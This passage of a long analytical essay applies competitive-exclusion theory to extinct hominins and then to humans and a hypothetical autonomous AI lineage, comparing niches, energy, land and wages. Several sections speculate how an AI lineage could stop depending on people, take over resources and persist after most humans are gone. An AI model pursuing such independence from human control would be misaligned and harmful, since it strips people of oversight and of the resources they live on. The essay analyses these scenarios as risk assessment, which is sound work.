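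A year later, Winterhalder (1981), in *Hominid paleoecology and competitive exclusion*, asked what would probably happen when one hominin species met another. He used foraging theory, which treats animals as if they were trying to get the most food for their effort. A patch of ground that a competitor has stripped may no longer be worth searching, but any tuber a forager does find is still just as good to eat. The two species would therefore begin by searching in different places, and perhaps at different times of day, while still eating much the same things. Differences in diet would probably evolve later.

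The Koobi Fora prints fit the later stage of this sequence better than the earlier one. If *Homo* and *P. boisei* walked the same ground, different habitats can't have been the main thing that kept them from competing, at least there. Different diets are a better candidate, and would also fit the evidence from their teeth.

Winterhalder also warned against inferring competition directly from the shapes of bones. Anatomists often separated two fossil species only if their measurements overlapped very little, but living competitors can coexist with more overlap than that in how they use their environment. Two hominins might therefore look too similar to be classified as separate species, yet differ enough ecologically to live in the same area.

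Winterhalder's most direct objection was to step 2 of Wolpoff's argument. He wrote that equating a niche with culture "has no analytic meaning". Culture is a way of getting resources, and two populations that both have it may be getting different resources. But another of his observations favours the hypothesis. Generalists usually lose to specialists when both compete for the specialists' food, so a species that lived in many ways should have been vulnerable in each of them. Winterhalder acknowledged that hominins seem to have been generalists and succeeded anyway.

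Ecologists still apply competitive exclusion to hominins, but often to ask how coexisting species differed. Owen-Smith (2025) treats it as a requirement that any coexisting hominin species must have met, so their coexistence is a reason to look for differences in how they lived.

### The version that survives

A more defensible form of the hypothesis is that when lineages with rich cumulative culture meet, they may overlap for a time, but only one persists. *P. boisei* is not a counterexample to this version, because nobody has shown that it had such culture. This version would also explain why *H. sapiens*, which once shared the planet with several other kinds of human, is now the only one left.

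The number of *Homo* species alive at once depends on the dates used. By the conventional dates in van Holstein and Foley's table, there were four between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago: *H. sapiens*, the Neanderthals, *H. erectus* in Asia and the very small *H. floresiensis* on the Indonesian island of Flores. Other researchers date the last *H. erectus* to more than 100,000 years ago and the last signs of *H. floresiensis* to about 50,000. But *H. sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, so it overlapped in time with all three on either set of dates. The table leaves out the Denisovans, an Asian group related to the Neanderthals and first identified from DNA.

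However, most of these populations lived far apart. Neanderthals were the only hominins in Europe for about 350,000 years, according to *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (2018). Species on separate continents can't exclude one another, so their long overlap in time is only weak evidence against the revised hypothesis. The outcome when species met is a better test, and the hypothesis does fairly well on it. Modern humans were in Europe by about 45,000 years ago, and on most current estimates Neanderthals had disappeared from nearly all of it about 5,000 years later.

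Neanderthals seem to have had enough culture to be a relevant case. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón* cites growing evidence that they used symbols, made complex tools and changed their diet to suit their surroundings. We can't confidently say the same of *H. floresiensis*, so its disappearance tells us less about competition between cultures.

Interbreeding complicates the question, because Neanderthals, Denisovans and modern humans all had children with one another. Some researchers describe them as a metapopulation, a set of populations linked by migration. Many people alive today carry Neanderthal DNA. In ASU News' *Archeologists investigate Ice Age hominins' adaptability to climate change*, the archaeologist Michael Barton describes a simulation in which Neanderthals coped well with a harsh climate by changing their behaviour. In the simulation, the same changes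 caused them to disappear as a recognisable population and left some of their genes in ours.

Wolpoff has used such exchanges to argue that *Homo* was a single species. In *Is There a Phylogeny of Homo?*, he argues that the genus was one lineage throughout the Pleistocene (about 2.6 million to 12,000 years ago), with populations that repeatedly separated and merged. On this view, *H. erectus* and the Neanderthals were both *H. sapiens*.

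Counting Neanderthals as members of our species would preserve the claim that there was only one species at a time, but it would remove the best evidence for exclusion, because their disappearance would no longer be a case of one species eliminating another. If they were a separate lineage, at least two lineages with elaborate cultures existed for a very long time, mostly in different places, and one partly absorbed the other. Advocates of the single-niche claim need the second interpretation, but they should accept that absorption differs from what happened to *Paramecium caudatum* in Gause's tubes, where it left no descendants.

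### Did competition eliminate the Neanderthals?

The Neanderthals are the best-studied case, and several teams have tried to separate the effects of competition from those of climate and chance. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) used software that ecologists had developed to map where a species can live. Instead of species, they mapped ways of making tools and settling the land, each of which they assigned to either Neanderthals or modern humans. The software used the locations of dated archaeological sites, simulated climates and terrain data to identify the combinations of conditions in which the sites occurred, then mapped everywhere else with similar conditions.

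They repeated this for three periods between 43,300 and 36,500 years ago. The first was mostly mild, the second very cold and dry in the south, and the third mild again. The niches of the two populations overlapped broadly in the first two periods. In the third, modern humans occupied places with average annual temperatures from 0 to 15 °C, while Neanderthals lived only in Mediterranean regions with averages of 6 to 14 °C and less rain.

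To test whether climate had caused this contraction, Banks and colleagues looked for the conditions Neanderthals had lived in during the cold period in the milder climate that followed. The area that apparently suited Neanderthals had grown, but they occupied only a small part of it, and the modern human range had expanded at the same time. The team concluded that competition had driven the Neanderthals to extinction.

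This was an ingenious way to tell the two explanations apart, but the evidence was thin. The last period included only five Neanderthal sites. Banks and colleagues wrote that the cold-period model predicted the locations of these sites better than chance, but their table gives p-values for this prediction of between 0.06 and 0.14, and even the lowest is just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Researchers also dispute whether Neanderthals were still alive in the last period. Some think that modern carbon contaminated the samples from late Neanderthal sites in Spain and Portugal, and that the youngest sites there are 41,000 to 42,000 years old. If this is right, the Neanderthals may have been gone before the contraction that Banks and colleagues tried to explain. But *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* still dates their disappearance from southern Iberia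 to about 36,000 years ago. Even with perfect dates, the method can't show that the two populations needed the same scarce food, because it compares climate and terrain.

### A model in which culture raises the carrying capacity

Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, asked whether a difference in culture would have been enough for modern humans to drive Neanderthals extinct. They started from the Lotka-Volterra equations but let each species' carrying capacity depend on its level of culture. In their model, a larger population produces more innovations, which allow it to support more people. A species on its own could therefore settle at either of two stable states, a small population with little culture or a large one with more, and historical accident could determine which.

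A follow-up by the same group, *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018), illustrates this with a low carrying capacity of 20 and a high one of 50. The two species are identical in growth rate, learning ability and everything else, except that modern humans start at the high level and Neanderthals at the low one.

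If the competition coefficient is 0.1, the equations settle at about 48 modern humans and 15 Neanderthals in each unit of territory. If it is 0.5, the 50 modern humans take up as much room as 25 Neanderthals would, in territory that can support only 20, so the Neanderthals die out. They die out at any coefficient of 20/50, or 0.4, and above. But if both species had been at the low level with a coefficient of 0.5, they would have coexisted, with about 13 of each.

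In the model, one species could therefore exclude another without being more intelligent. Modern humans could even have been outnumbered at the start. A small group with more culture could displace a larger group with less, and its growing numbers would then support still more culture, as Feldman's team explained in *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (Stanford News, 2016). Gilpin and colleagues found such displacement more likely when populations grew faster than their culture changed, or when a larger gap in culture made competition more intense.

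Wakano and colleagues added geography and found that modern humans could arrive in two waves. A thin first wave makes use of whatever the Neanderthals don't, and the two species live side by side at low density. The speed of this wave is

v = 2√(Dr(1 − b))

where D measures how far people move, r is the growth rate and b is the competition coefficient. The more the niches overlap, the slower the wave, because there is less unused room for newcomers. A second wave, with more people and more culture, can then replace the Neanderthals. When the team raised the coefficient to 0.95, a zone of coexistence still formed and grew before the second wave reached it.

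But if raising the carrying capacity takes a great many skilled people, the second wave runs backwards, and both species end up living at low density throughout Africa and Eurasia. Nobody knows how many skilled toolmakers a Stone Age population needed, so the model can't show that exclusion was inevitable. It also leaves out interbreeding, and it starts with modern humans at the high level and Neanderthals at the low one. The team admitted that this starting point might look like special pleading, though some less favourable ones led to the same result.

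All these models also assume competition. An early example, *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, assumed that both populations shared a niche and found that extinction was apparently unavoidable. Such a model can show what follows from sharing a niche, but it can't be evidence that the populations shared one.

### Explanations without a better competitor

In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) modelled Neanderthal populations that were already small when modern humans arrived. In a small population, close relatives are more likely to have children together, people may struggle to find mates or enough help (an Allee effect), and a few bad years can be fatal. The researchers concluded that these factors might have been enough to cause extinction, even if Neanderthals had been identical to modern humans in thinking and culture and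 had never competed with them.

Evidence from before the final contact suggests something similar. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* found that the area suitable for Neanderthals stayed the same or grew in that period while their population fell. It suggests that Neanderthals had split into isolated groups that could no longer reach better territory or exchange members. But *H. sapiens* was moving into Eurasia by the end of this period, so its arrival may have added to the decline.

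Modern humans could also have replaced Neanderthals through numbers alone. *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* discusses neutral explanations, in which neither population has any advantage per person. Modern humans replace Neanderthals because there are more of them, or because more of them keep arriving. This would still be displacement, but it would not show that modern humans were better at living in the shared niche.

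Other work supports competition as the cause. Institute for Basic Science's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* describes simulations in which only competition with *H. sapiens*, not abrupt climate change or interbreeding, could account for such a rapid disappearance. The result depends on how quickly the Neanderthals vanished, so the dispute over dates affects it too.

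*Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* comes closer to supporting the exclusion argument because it links the two populations' coexistence to the number of large plant-eating animals the land could support, and these animals are a resource that can run short.

Competition probably contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction, since they disappeared soon after the arrival of a similar species that hunted many of the same animals. But the evidence doesn't show that competition alone would have caused it, and small, fragmented populations like theirs are easy to displace.

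### Did more species of *Homo* leave less room for new ones?

Van Holstein and Foley looked for signs of competition across the whole hominin record. In many vertebrate groups, new species appear more slowly as the number of existing species rises, apparently because fewer niches remain. If culture left room for only one species, this pattern should be especially strong in *Homo*, and extinctions should become more frequent when more species compete.

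They compiled 385 records of hominin fossils and estimated when each of 17 species appeared and disappeared. Because the oldest known fossil of a species is almost certainly younger than the species itself, they used two statistical models of how likely fossils are to survive and compared the results with those from the conventional dates. They then tested whether speciation and extinction rates rose or fell with the number of species alive at the time.

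For hominins as a whole, new species seem to have appeared more slowly when there were already many, but within *Homo* they appeared faster. The table shows the probability of the stated direction in each analysis.

| Relationship | Conventional dates | Models allowing for missing fossils |
|---|---|---|
| All hominins: more species, slower speciation | 82% | 73% and 82% |
| *Homo*: more species, faster speciation | 68% | 78% and 84% |
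| *Homo*: more species, less extinction | 77% | 99% and 100% |

A separate analysis of a hominin family tree also found that speciation in *Homo* rose with the number of species. Van Holstein and Foley suggest that technology helped *Homo* spread into new habitats, where populations then diverged. Fire and intensive hunting may also have changed landscapes in ways that created openings for other hominins. This account contradicts Wolpoff's expectation that culture would prevent new species from forming.

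The result for extinction is harder to interpret. It might mean that other species of *Homo* somehow offered protection. But van Holstein and Foley think one species with a new way of life may sometimes have replaced several older ones at about the same time, and they mention *H. sapiens* as a possible example. If so, the result would support a weaker form of the single-niche claim, in which cultural lineages multiply for a long time until one displaces the rest. They couldn't rule out that changes in climate had killed off several species together.

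The models that allowed for missing fossils included only seven species of *Homo*, and one is still alive, so the extinction pattern is based on six cases. The 95 per cent intervals for speciation all included zero. Wolpoff could also object that the analysis treats populations he considers one species as several.

### What one surviving species can show

The survival of a single species is weaker evidence of competition than it seems, because chance could easily produce the same result. Suppose five human lineages were alive 100,000 years ago, and each had a 30 per cent chance of surviving until now, regardless of what happened to the others. The probability that exactly one would survive is 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or about 36 per cent. If none had survived, nobody would be here to ask the question, and excluding that case raises the probability to 43 per cent, even with no competition between the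 lineages.

The timing and location of the other hominins' disappearances are more informative than the number of species left. If Neanderthals, Denisovans and *H. floresiensis* each vanished soon after modern humans reached their territory, coincidence is a less plausible explanation. But these would not be three independent tests of a rule about culture, because the newcomer was *H. sapiens* each time. As Tattersall's remark about Mayr implies, the cause might be something peculiar to our species, such as unusual aggression, large social networks or diseases the others had no resistance to.

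Our species might also have survived because it could live in a wide range of environments. Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *Homo Sapiens Developed a New Ecological Niche* describes *H. sapiens* as a "generalist specialist", able to occupy many environments and to specialise in each. A species spread across deserts, rainforests and the Arctic is less likely to die out from any one cause, whether or not it has competitors. If other hominins with culture lacked this range, then hominins with culture didn't all share one niche, contrary to Wolpoff's second step.

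Neanderthals had intelligence and culture but still disappeared as a separate population, so these traits don't guarantee survival. The hominin record can't show that a lineage with culture must exclude every other, because nobody knows how often such lineages have coexisted or would have done so under other conditions. Neanderthals and modern humans also had similar bodies and hunted many of the same animals. AI would share much of our culture but wouldn't need food, so the hominin record contains no case quite like it.

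## Along which niche dimensions do humans and AI differ?

Humans and AI both need land, energy and metals, so the fact that AI doesn't need food doesn't show how far apart their niches are. Hutchinson's method allows a fuller comparison by marking a lineage's limits along each niche dimension. Applying it to AI means treating an AI lineage as a population, which is a stretch, but the single-niche claim depends on the same assumption.

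### What would it mean for an AI lineage to persist?

Bardi counts model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), architectures and training methods as the things that replicate, but counting running copies is a simpler way to measure a population. A copy's life begins when a person or a program loads the weights onto a machine and runs them, and ends when the machine stops. Copies of one model are identical, so new traits come from successor models, which developers train afresh or distil from older ones. The lineage persists if new copies and successors start up at least as fast as old copies shut down, as when a company retires a model and moves its users to the next version.

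An AI lineage can also lie dormant, like a seed, because stored weights use no power. Its hardware can be stored at temperatures where it couldn't run. Lenovo's specification, *ASHRAE class compliance information*, allows storage from −40 to 60 °C, while machines in one common class run only between 10 and 35 °C. An AI lineage could therefore survive a power failure of several years if someone were there afterwards to restart the machines.

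### Where people can live

Xu, Kohler and colleagues measured the human climate niche by plotting population density against average annual temperature (*Future of the human climate niche*, 2020). They found that for at least 6,000 years people have concentrated in places that average about 11 to 15 °C. A smaller cluster lies at 20 to 25 °C, mostly in the Indian monsoon region. Crops and livestock follow much the same pattern. The team thought temperature was a cause of this pattern, partly because extreme heat makes farm work harder and partly because a separate study of 166 countries had found that economic output was highest at about 13 °C.

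A 2023 revision by Lenton, Xu and colleagues, *Quantifying the human cost of global warming*, matched population and climate data more closely in time. It put the main peak at about 12 °C and the second at about 27 °C.

These peaks show where people are most concentrated, but Hutchinson defined a niche by the limits beyond which a species can't persist. In *The climate niche of Homo Sapiens*, Tol (2023) drew a boundary around every combination of temperature and rainfall in which people live. It included almost every climate on the inhabited continents, except the very cold ones and some that are both very wet and hot. Xu's team had excluded the outer 10 per cent of the modelled population from the niche, and Tol objected that those people are clearly surviving too.

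Klinger and Ryan (2022), in *Population distribution within the human climate niche*, also found a broad niche. Large populations live at nearly every average annual temperature from 0 to 30 °C, and more people live between 20 and 30 °C than between 10 and 20 °C. Cold is a more serious barrier than heat. Less than 1 per cent of people live where the average is below freezing, although almost 20 per cent of land, excluding Antarctica and Greenland, is that cold.

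For a comparison with AI, I think the boundary is more useful than the peaks, since a competitor could displace people in Siberia as well as in France. But people already live in the hottest places on Earth, so the boundary can't show how much more heat they could stand. Physiology gives a better idea. Lenton and colleagues note that air above 40 °C can be lethal, and that a wet-bulb temperature of about 35 °C can kill because the body can no longer cool itself. (Wet-bulb temperature is the lowest temperature that evaporating water can produce in the surrounding air.)

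Selby, Hulme and Cramer (2024), in *There is no human climate niche*, reject the concept as determinist and say it misses the main sources of people's vulnerability to climate. They may well be right that a temperature curve is a poor guide to who will suffer, because wealth and politics matter so much. But sweat stops cooling the body at some point in rich and poor countries alike, and a niche in Hutchinson's sense needs only limits of that kind.

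### What servers can tolerate

ASHRAE, an American engineering society, publishes guidelines for the air that data centres supply to their machines. Unlike Hutchinson's model, ASHRAE's slides on the guidelines (2015) distinguish an allowable range, in which equipment should function, from a recommended range that gives high reliability, low power use and the best performance.

A table in ASHRAE Journal (2022) recommends 18 to 27 °C for most server equipment. Lenton and colleagues give 22 to 26 °C as the best range for human comfort, so people and servers do well at nearly the same temperatures, and both rely on buildings to keep the weather out. The servers' range is not comparable with the human peak at 12 °C, which is an annual average outdoors rather than an indoor temperature.

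Lenovo's specification includes a hardier class of machine that runs at 5 to 45 °C. The maximum temperature falls with altitude, presumably because thin air carries away less heat. For the class that runs at up to 35 °C near sea level, it falls by 1 °C for every 300 metres above 900 metres, to 28 °C at 3,000 metres. The highest altitude allowed is 3,050 metres. The Bolivian city of El Alto is about a kilometre higher, but engineers could design a server to run there if there were demand for one.

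ASHRAE's guidelines have mostly become more permissive over successive editions, partly by adding classes of machine with broader operating ranges. But the 2021 edition put densely packed servers in their own class, with a recommended range of only 18 to 22 °C, and Data Center Knowledge reports that supplying this cooler air reduces energy efficiency. The guidelines allow a relative humidity of up to 70 per cent if test strips of copper and silver corrode slowly, but recommend 50 per cent or less if they corrode quickly, because the air then probably contains pollutants.

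Oxygen separates humans from AI more clearly than temperature does. People die within minutes without oxygen, while servers use air only to carry off heat, which liquid can do instead.

### Food and electricity

A human body runs on roughly 100 watts. Hamilton shows that industrial life has hardly changed this, and that people everywhere use about as much energy in their bodies as other mammals of their size. The energy people use outside their bodies ranged in 2014 from 200 watts per person in South Sudan to 26,000 in Qatar. Hamilton puts humanity's total energy use at about 20 trillion watts. Eight billion bodies account for 0.8 trillion of that, or 4 per cent, and the rest is mainly fuel and electricity.

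Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 billion watts, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is about 7 per cent of the energy human bodies use and less than 0.3 per cent of humanity's total energy use. AI uses less than this, since data centres also do plenty of other work.

World electricity consumption was 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust*, so data centres used about 1.7 per cent of it. The agency expects them to use around 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which it says is slightly more than Japan uses today. In November, the agency still thought their demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

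People need food and servers need electricity, so in one sense their diets don't overlap. But food is only 4 per cent of human energy use, and the other 96 per cent is of a kind that machines could use too. People need much of that energy to sustain their present numbers, since it runs tractors, makes fertiliser and pumps water. Hamilton puts the population before farming at around 10 million.

Whether data centres compete with humans for electricity depends partly on how competition is defined. Current statistics count their electricity use as human consumption. In *AI vs. Humans as Processors in an Environment*, a discussion on the website Physics Forums, BillTre argued that using the same limited resource is enough to count as competition. Another member replied that nobody accuses electric cars of competing with humans for electricity, because humans use the cars. Ecologists would agree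 with BillTre, since bacteria compete without wanting anything. But the reply correctly implies that people control the supply today. A data centre resembles a crop that people choose to water, as long as they can cut it off whenever its demands start to hurt them.

### The remaining axes

The table compares the two lineages on each axis. Where no source is given, the entry is common knowledge.

| Axis | Humans | AI lineage today | Source of figures |
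|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 22–26 °C is comfortable; above 40 °C can be lethal | 18–27 °C recommended; 5–45 °C for the hardiest class | Lenton and colleagues; ASHRAE Journal; Lenovo |
| Oxygen | Essential | Not needed | |
| Water | For drinking and crops; most people live within 3 km of fresh water | For cooling at many sites | Lenton and colleagues |
| Energy | About 100 watts of food per person, plus fuel and electricity | Electricity: 55 billion watts on average for all data centres | Hamilton; IEA |
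| Land | Crops, pasture and homes | Data centres and power supply | |
| Materials | Nutrients for bodies; metals for technology | Silicon, aluminium, copper, gallium, tantalum and others | Bardi |
| Time to reproduce | Two to three decades | Minutes or hours for a copy; months or longer for a successor | |
| Space | Temporary stays, but no births | Computers run there, but people make them on Earth | Hamilton |
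| The other lineage | Not needed | People supply chips, power and repairs | IEA |

The difference between food and electricity matters least for land, because a field can hold wheat or solar panels. At Bardi's best sites on the ground, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre. If panels turn a fifth of it into electricity, supplying every data centre in the world would take about 1,400 square kilometres of panels, a little less than the area of Greater London. The world has roughly 15 million square kilometres of cropland. But after 14 doublings the panels would cover more land than that, so today's small overlap is little reassurance about a population that can keep growing.

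How fast AI can grow depends on its hardware, because a model's files can be copied quickly but each copy needs a machine that somebody has to build. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of data centres designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months, so it doubled in less than a year. By contrast, the human population was 4.4 billion in 1980 and had not yet doubled when it reached 8 billion in 2022.

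Hutchinson wrote that a long life and long generations make a population more stable, which is why famine and disease rarely reduce human numbers as drastically as bad weather reduces insects. He added that the same traits become a disadvantage when a powerful new predator, presumably humans, appears, as happened to the elephant and the rhinoceros. A fast-growing competitor could cause a similar problem for people, since they would have few generations in which to adjust.

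Hamilton argues that most definitions of the human niche would leave out space, since nobody has reproduced there. By the same standard, space isn't part of AI's niche either. A model can run on a satellite without air, food or water, which looks like an advantage over humans, but the satellite can't make another one, and when its chips fail the replacements have to come from Earth.

### People as part of AI's environment

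Hutchinson allowed any property outside the organism to serve as a niche dimension, so human labour can be one for AI. It might be measured in hours of work per year per unit of computing power. AI needs a minimum amount of this labour, below which machines break down faster than people replace them.

The AI industry depends on many kinds of work, as the IEA's account of it shows. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, is likely to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and slow grid connections are holding up projects. Data centres also need batteries, because their servers' power demand can swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second. The memory, turbines, grid connections and batteries all depend on miners, factory workers, engineers and electricians.

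AI also needs people's money and consent. Large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, but the IEA says that data centres have become too expensive for companies to fund alone. Growth therefore depends on what investors expect to earn. Some communities are resisting new projects. A fall in the stock market or opposition from a town council can make a place unsuitable for AI even if it has plenty of power and cool air.

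Hutchinson called a place "incomplete" relative to a species if none of the conditions in the species' niche occurred there. An Earth without people would be incomplete relative to today's AI, or would become so once the existing machines wore out. It would have sunlight, sand and copper ore, but not the chips and electricity supply that AI needs. AI's present fundamental niche therefore lies largely inside the conditions that humans maintain. These include conditions in places where people don't live, such as satellites, which people built and launched. Humans don't depend on AI in this way, since they lived without it until very recently.

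Robots that could mine ore, make chips, build power stations and repair one another would reduce AI's dependence on people, as would factories simple enough to run with very few workers. But progress in one part of the supply chain doesn't remove the need for people in the others. If machines could do everything except make the lenses for chip factories, the AI lineage would still die out some years after the last human lens-makers were gone.

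An AI lineage that needed 100,000 technicians would have reason to keep them alive, or at least would not outlast them, but it could persist if the other eight billion people disappeared. Dependence on people therefore protects humanity as a whole only while AI needs a large part of it, or while the people AI needs insist on protecting the rest.

### Why two general intelligences might converge

The differences in the table come largely from the two lineages' bodies. The best argument that their niches will converge is that intelligence makes bodies matter less. A generally intelligent lineage can come to tolerate a wider range of conditions on almost any dimension. It can heat a cold place, bring water to a dry one and extract metals from poor ores. Two such lineages may therefore end up using the same places and inputs, however different they were at the start.

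Human history supports this. We have the bodies of tropical apes, yet Tol finds that technology has let people live in very hot, cold, dry or wet places for at least 12,000 years. More recently, the US population has shifted towards warmer regions. *Demographic Amplification of Climate Change* estimates that the average temperature Americans experienced rose by more than 1.5 °C between 1920 and 2000, of which the changing climate accounted for only 0.24 °C. *Demographic Amplification of Climate Change Experienced by the Contiguous United States Population* attributes much of the rise to faster population growth in warm regions, and air conditioning presumably contributed to that growth.

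As people became more capable, they began to use fuel, electricity and metals as well as food, until food made up only 4 per cent of their energy use, according to Hamilton's figures. Human technology has moved our niche towards the inputs that machines use. An autonomous AI lineage might also move towards our niche by learning to exploit whatever energy and minerals it could find, including those under our fields.

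But technology widens the human niche without removing the body's needs. A person in Antarctica still needs food, which somebody has to grow elsewhere. Lenton and colleagues think technology has limited potential to expand the human climate niche, because most countries try to grow much of their own food and crops have climate limits too. Tol estimates that farmers have extended the range of temperatures in which crops grow by only about 1 °C per thousand years. So human needs probably won't fully converge with those of machines.

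The argument also conflates what a lineage can use with what it would choose to use. Intelligence might let an AI run servers in a flooded rice field, but doing so would take more resources than on dry, level ground with strong sun. Two lineages with very wide tolerances can still settle in different places if the resources they need in each place differ enough.

### Would AI move somewhere else?

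Bardi argues from this difference in costs that humans and AI can coexist. He expects AI to run on solar power and to spread first into deserts such as the Sahara, the Atacama and the Gobi, where few people have ever lived. Solar panels do badly in wet tropical forests, in monsoon regions, under persistent cloud and beyond about 60 degrees of latitude. Most AI would then move to orbit, where waste heat and radiation would cause problems, but Bardi thinks engineers or the AIs themselves could solve them.

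Bardi thinks AI would be unlikely to bother with fossil fuels, but present trends don't fit this. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power may supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Most data centre operators prefer to connect to the grid, where they share a supply with homes and factories. But people choose these sites and want the data centres running soon and near existing networks, while an autonomous lineage might choose differently.

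Whether AI would move to orbit depends on cost. A solar panel there receives nearly seven times as much sunlight as one at the best sites on the ground, so it is the better buy only if making, launching and maintaining it costs less than about seven times as much. Bardi thinks the effective advantage is closer to ten or fifteen times, which would justify a higher cost. Even if orbit is the better buy, AI could keep using land on Earth. It would stop only if some other constraint, such as a shortage of chips, made it worth putting every machine in the best available spot. Bardi assumes a constraint of this kind when he says that AI would concentrate its "limited resources" in space.

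Minerals are a bigger problem for him, because AI would still need them after it had all the sunlight it could use. He suggests that it could mine the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, but admits that nobody knows whether they hold better supplies of everything it would need. Copper, for example, may be rare beyond Earth. Even this account, the most optimistic one of separate niches, includes a competition for metals that humans lose. He expects AI to mine whatever people have left in the ground, so humans would have to recycle the ruins of their civilisation, probably with simpler technology and a smaller population.

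He is also inconsistent about which regions would go to humans and which to AI. His list of places unsuited to solar power would leave humans the monsoon valleys and the wet tropics, where a great many people live. But he later gives humans the temperate and polar regions and lets AI keep some of the equatorial ones. By Klinger and Ryan's figures, moving everyone out of regions with average temperatures above 20 °C would displace more than half of the people who live in regions averaging between 10 and 30 °C.

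### The shape of the overlap

Today AI's niche is nested inside the human niche in an unusual way, because AI can persist only in conditions that people maintain, while people can persist without AI. In Hutchinson's nested case, the lineage with the inner niche is at risk of exclusion, and at present that would be AI. People and AI both use electricity, water, land and metals, but only people need food and oxygen.

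Greater autonomy could reverse the nesting, so that the human fundamental niche lay largely inside AI's. People would have a refuge in Hutchinson's sense only if they could live in some environmental conditions where AI couldn't. The table includes no good candidate. Oxygen doesn't stop a server from working, machines can run in hotter air than people can safely bear, and better engineering could deal with humidity and altitude. An AI lineage that could build and power its own machines might therefore persist almost anywhere people can, and in many places they can't.

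The two lineages might still overlap only partly in the resources they actually use. A cloudy valley with good soil can feed a village but is a poor site for solar panels, and AI may be able to build more cheaply elsewhere. People there would be safe from competition only as long as the valley was worth more to them than to the machines, which could change if an AI lineage ran out of better sites or found copper under the soil.

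## Would humans keep a place if AI were better at every cognitive task?

Humans might keep a niche, in the looser sense of a role in an economy, even if machines could do everything better. Unlike two species of *Paramecium* that live on the same bacteria, people could trade with their competitors, whether with the AI systems themselves or with whoever owns them.

### Why the weaker producer still gets work

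Comparative advantage is the ability to produce something at a lower cost in forgone output than another producer. The idea goes back to the economist David Ricardo, who published it in 1817. Suppose an AI and a human can each spend an hour on either research or care, with these results:

| | Research per hour | Care per hour | Research given up for each unit of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
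| Human | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both research and care, but it gives up 5 units of research for each unit of care it provides, while the human gives up only 0.5. The human therefore has a comparative advantage in care, and both are better off if the human provides care in exchange for between 0.5 and 5 units of research per unit.

If each unit of care trades for 2 units of research, the human can spend an hour producing 2 units of care and trade them for 4 units of research. An hour of the human's own research would have produced only 1. The AI could have provided the same care in a tenth of an hour, but it would have given up 10 units of research to do so. By giving the human 4 units instead, it gains 6.

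Making the AI faster at everything doesn't remove the human's comparative advantage. The economist Josh Hendrickson shows this in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (2026) with two people who grow carrots and bananas. One becomes ten times more productive at both, but he still gives up four carrots for each banana he grows. The other gives up fewer, so she should go on growing the bananas.

### What the role would pay

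Suppose anyone can start another copy of the AI for 1 dollar an hour. The AI provides as much care in a tenth of an hour as a human does in an hour, so nobody has reason to pay more than 10 cents for an hour of human care. An hour of research would earn the human only 1 cent. The human therefore still has a comparative advantage in care and still finds work, but earns at most a dollar for a ten-hour day.

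Hendrickson gives the general rule. If w is the wage, c the cost of computing power, and L and A the productivity of labour and AI at some task, employers choose the human when

w/L < c/A

In the example, this means w/2 < c/20, so the wage has to stay below a tenth of c. The rule allows a wage below the cost of food. Matthew Barnett (2025) makes this point in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, against writers who cite comparative advantage as reassurance. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task.) A 2026 essay, *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, adds that we can't infer from the principle how many jobs there will be or who will get the gains.

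A person in this position resembles the losing species under Tilman's rule. That species can still find some food, but its rival leaves less than it needs. Barnett makes a similar point about wages. When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people would die until labour became scarce enough for wages to recover. If AI can do the same work, wages can settle at the cost of running the AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

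But people can live on things other than wages. Barnett mentions dividends, government welfare and charity, and says he is not predicting that humans will starve.

The 10-cent figure also depends on the price of the AI. If an AI hour cost 1,000 dollars, the same hour of human care could earn up to 100 dollars. Much of the dispute over human work is therefore about whether AI will stay expensive.

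### Will computing power stay scarce?

The economics writer Noah Smith made the best-known argument that humans would keep a place in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026). AI needs computing power and human brains don't, so a limit on computing power restricts AI without restricting people. In his example, a given amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in a doctor's appointment, where a human doctor would produce $200, but it could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering. It therefore makes sense to use the AI for engineering and leave the appointment to the human, even though the AI is five times better at it.

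Critics often answer that computing power will become extremely cheap. Smith replies that abundance makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's most valuable uses and therefore the value of AI's time. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* likewise predicts that demand for computing power will grow faster than its cost falls. Hendrickson adds that wages will fall relative to the price of computing power until people are cheaper than AI for some tasks, and that cheaper labour will encourage firms to invent new tasks for people. He acknowledges that this would be little comfort if wages had to fall to subsistence.

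The Harvard economist David Deming also argues, in a 2026 podcast, that work will not disappear even if machines are better at everything. He names Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, as his friendly opponent on whether this still holds when AI is free and people can copy it without limit. A commenter on *What about the horses* estimates that raising and training a new human worker takes about 20 years and 300,000 dollars, while starting a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. But each AI worker still needs a machine to run on, and machines are the scarce resource in Smith's argument.

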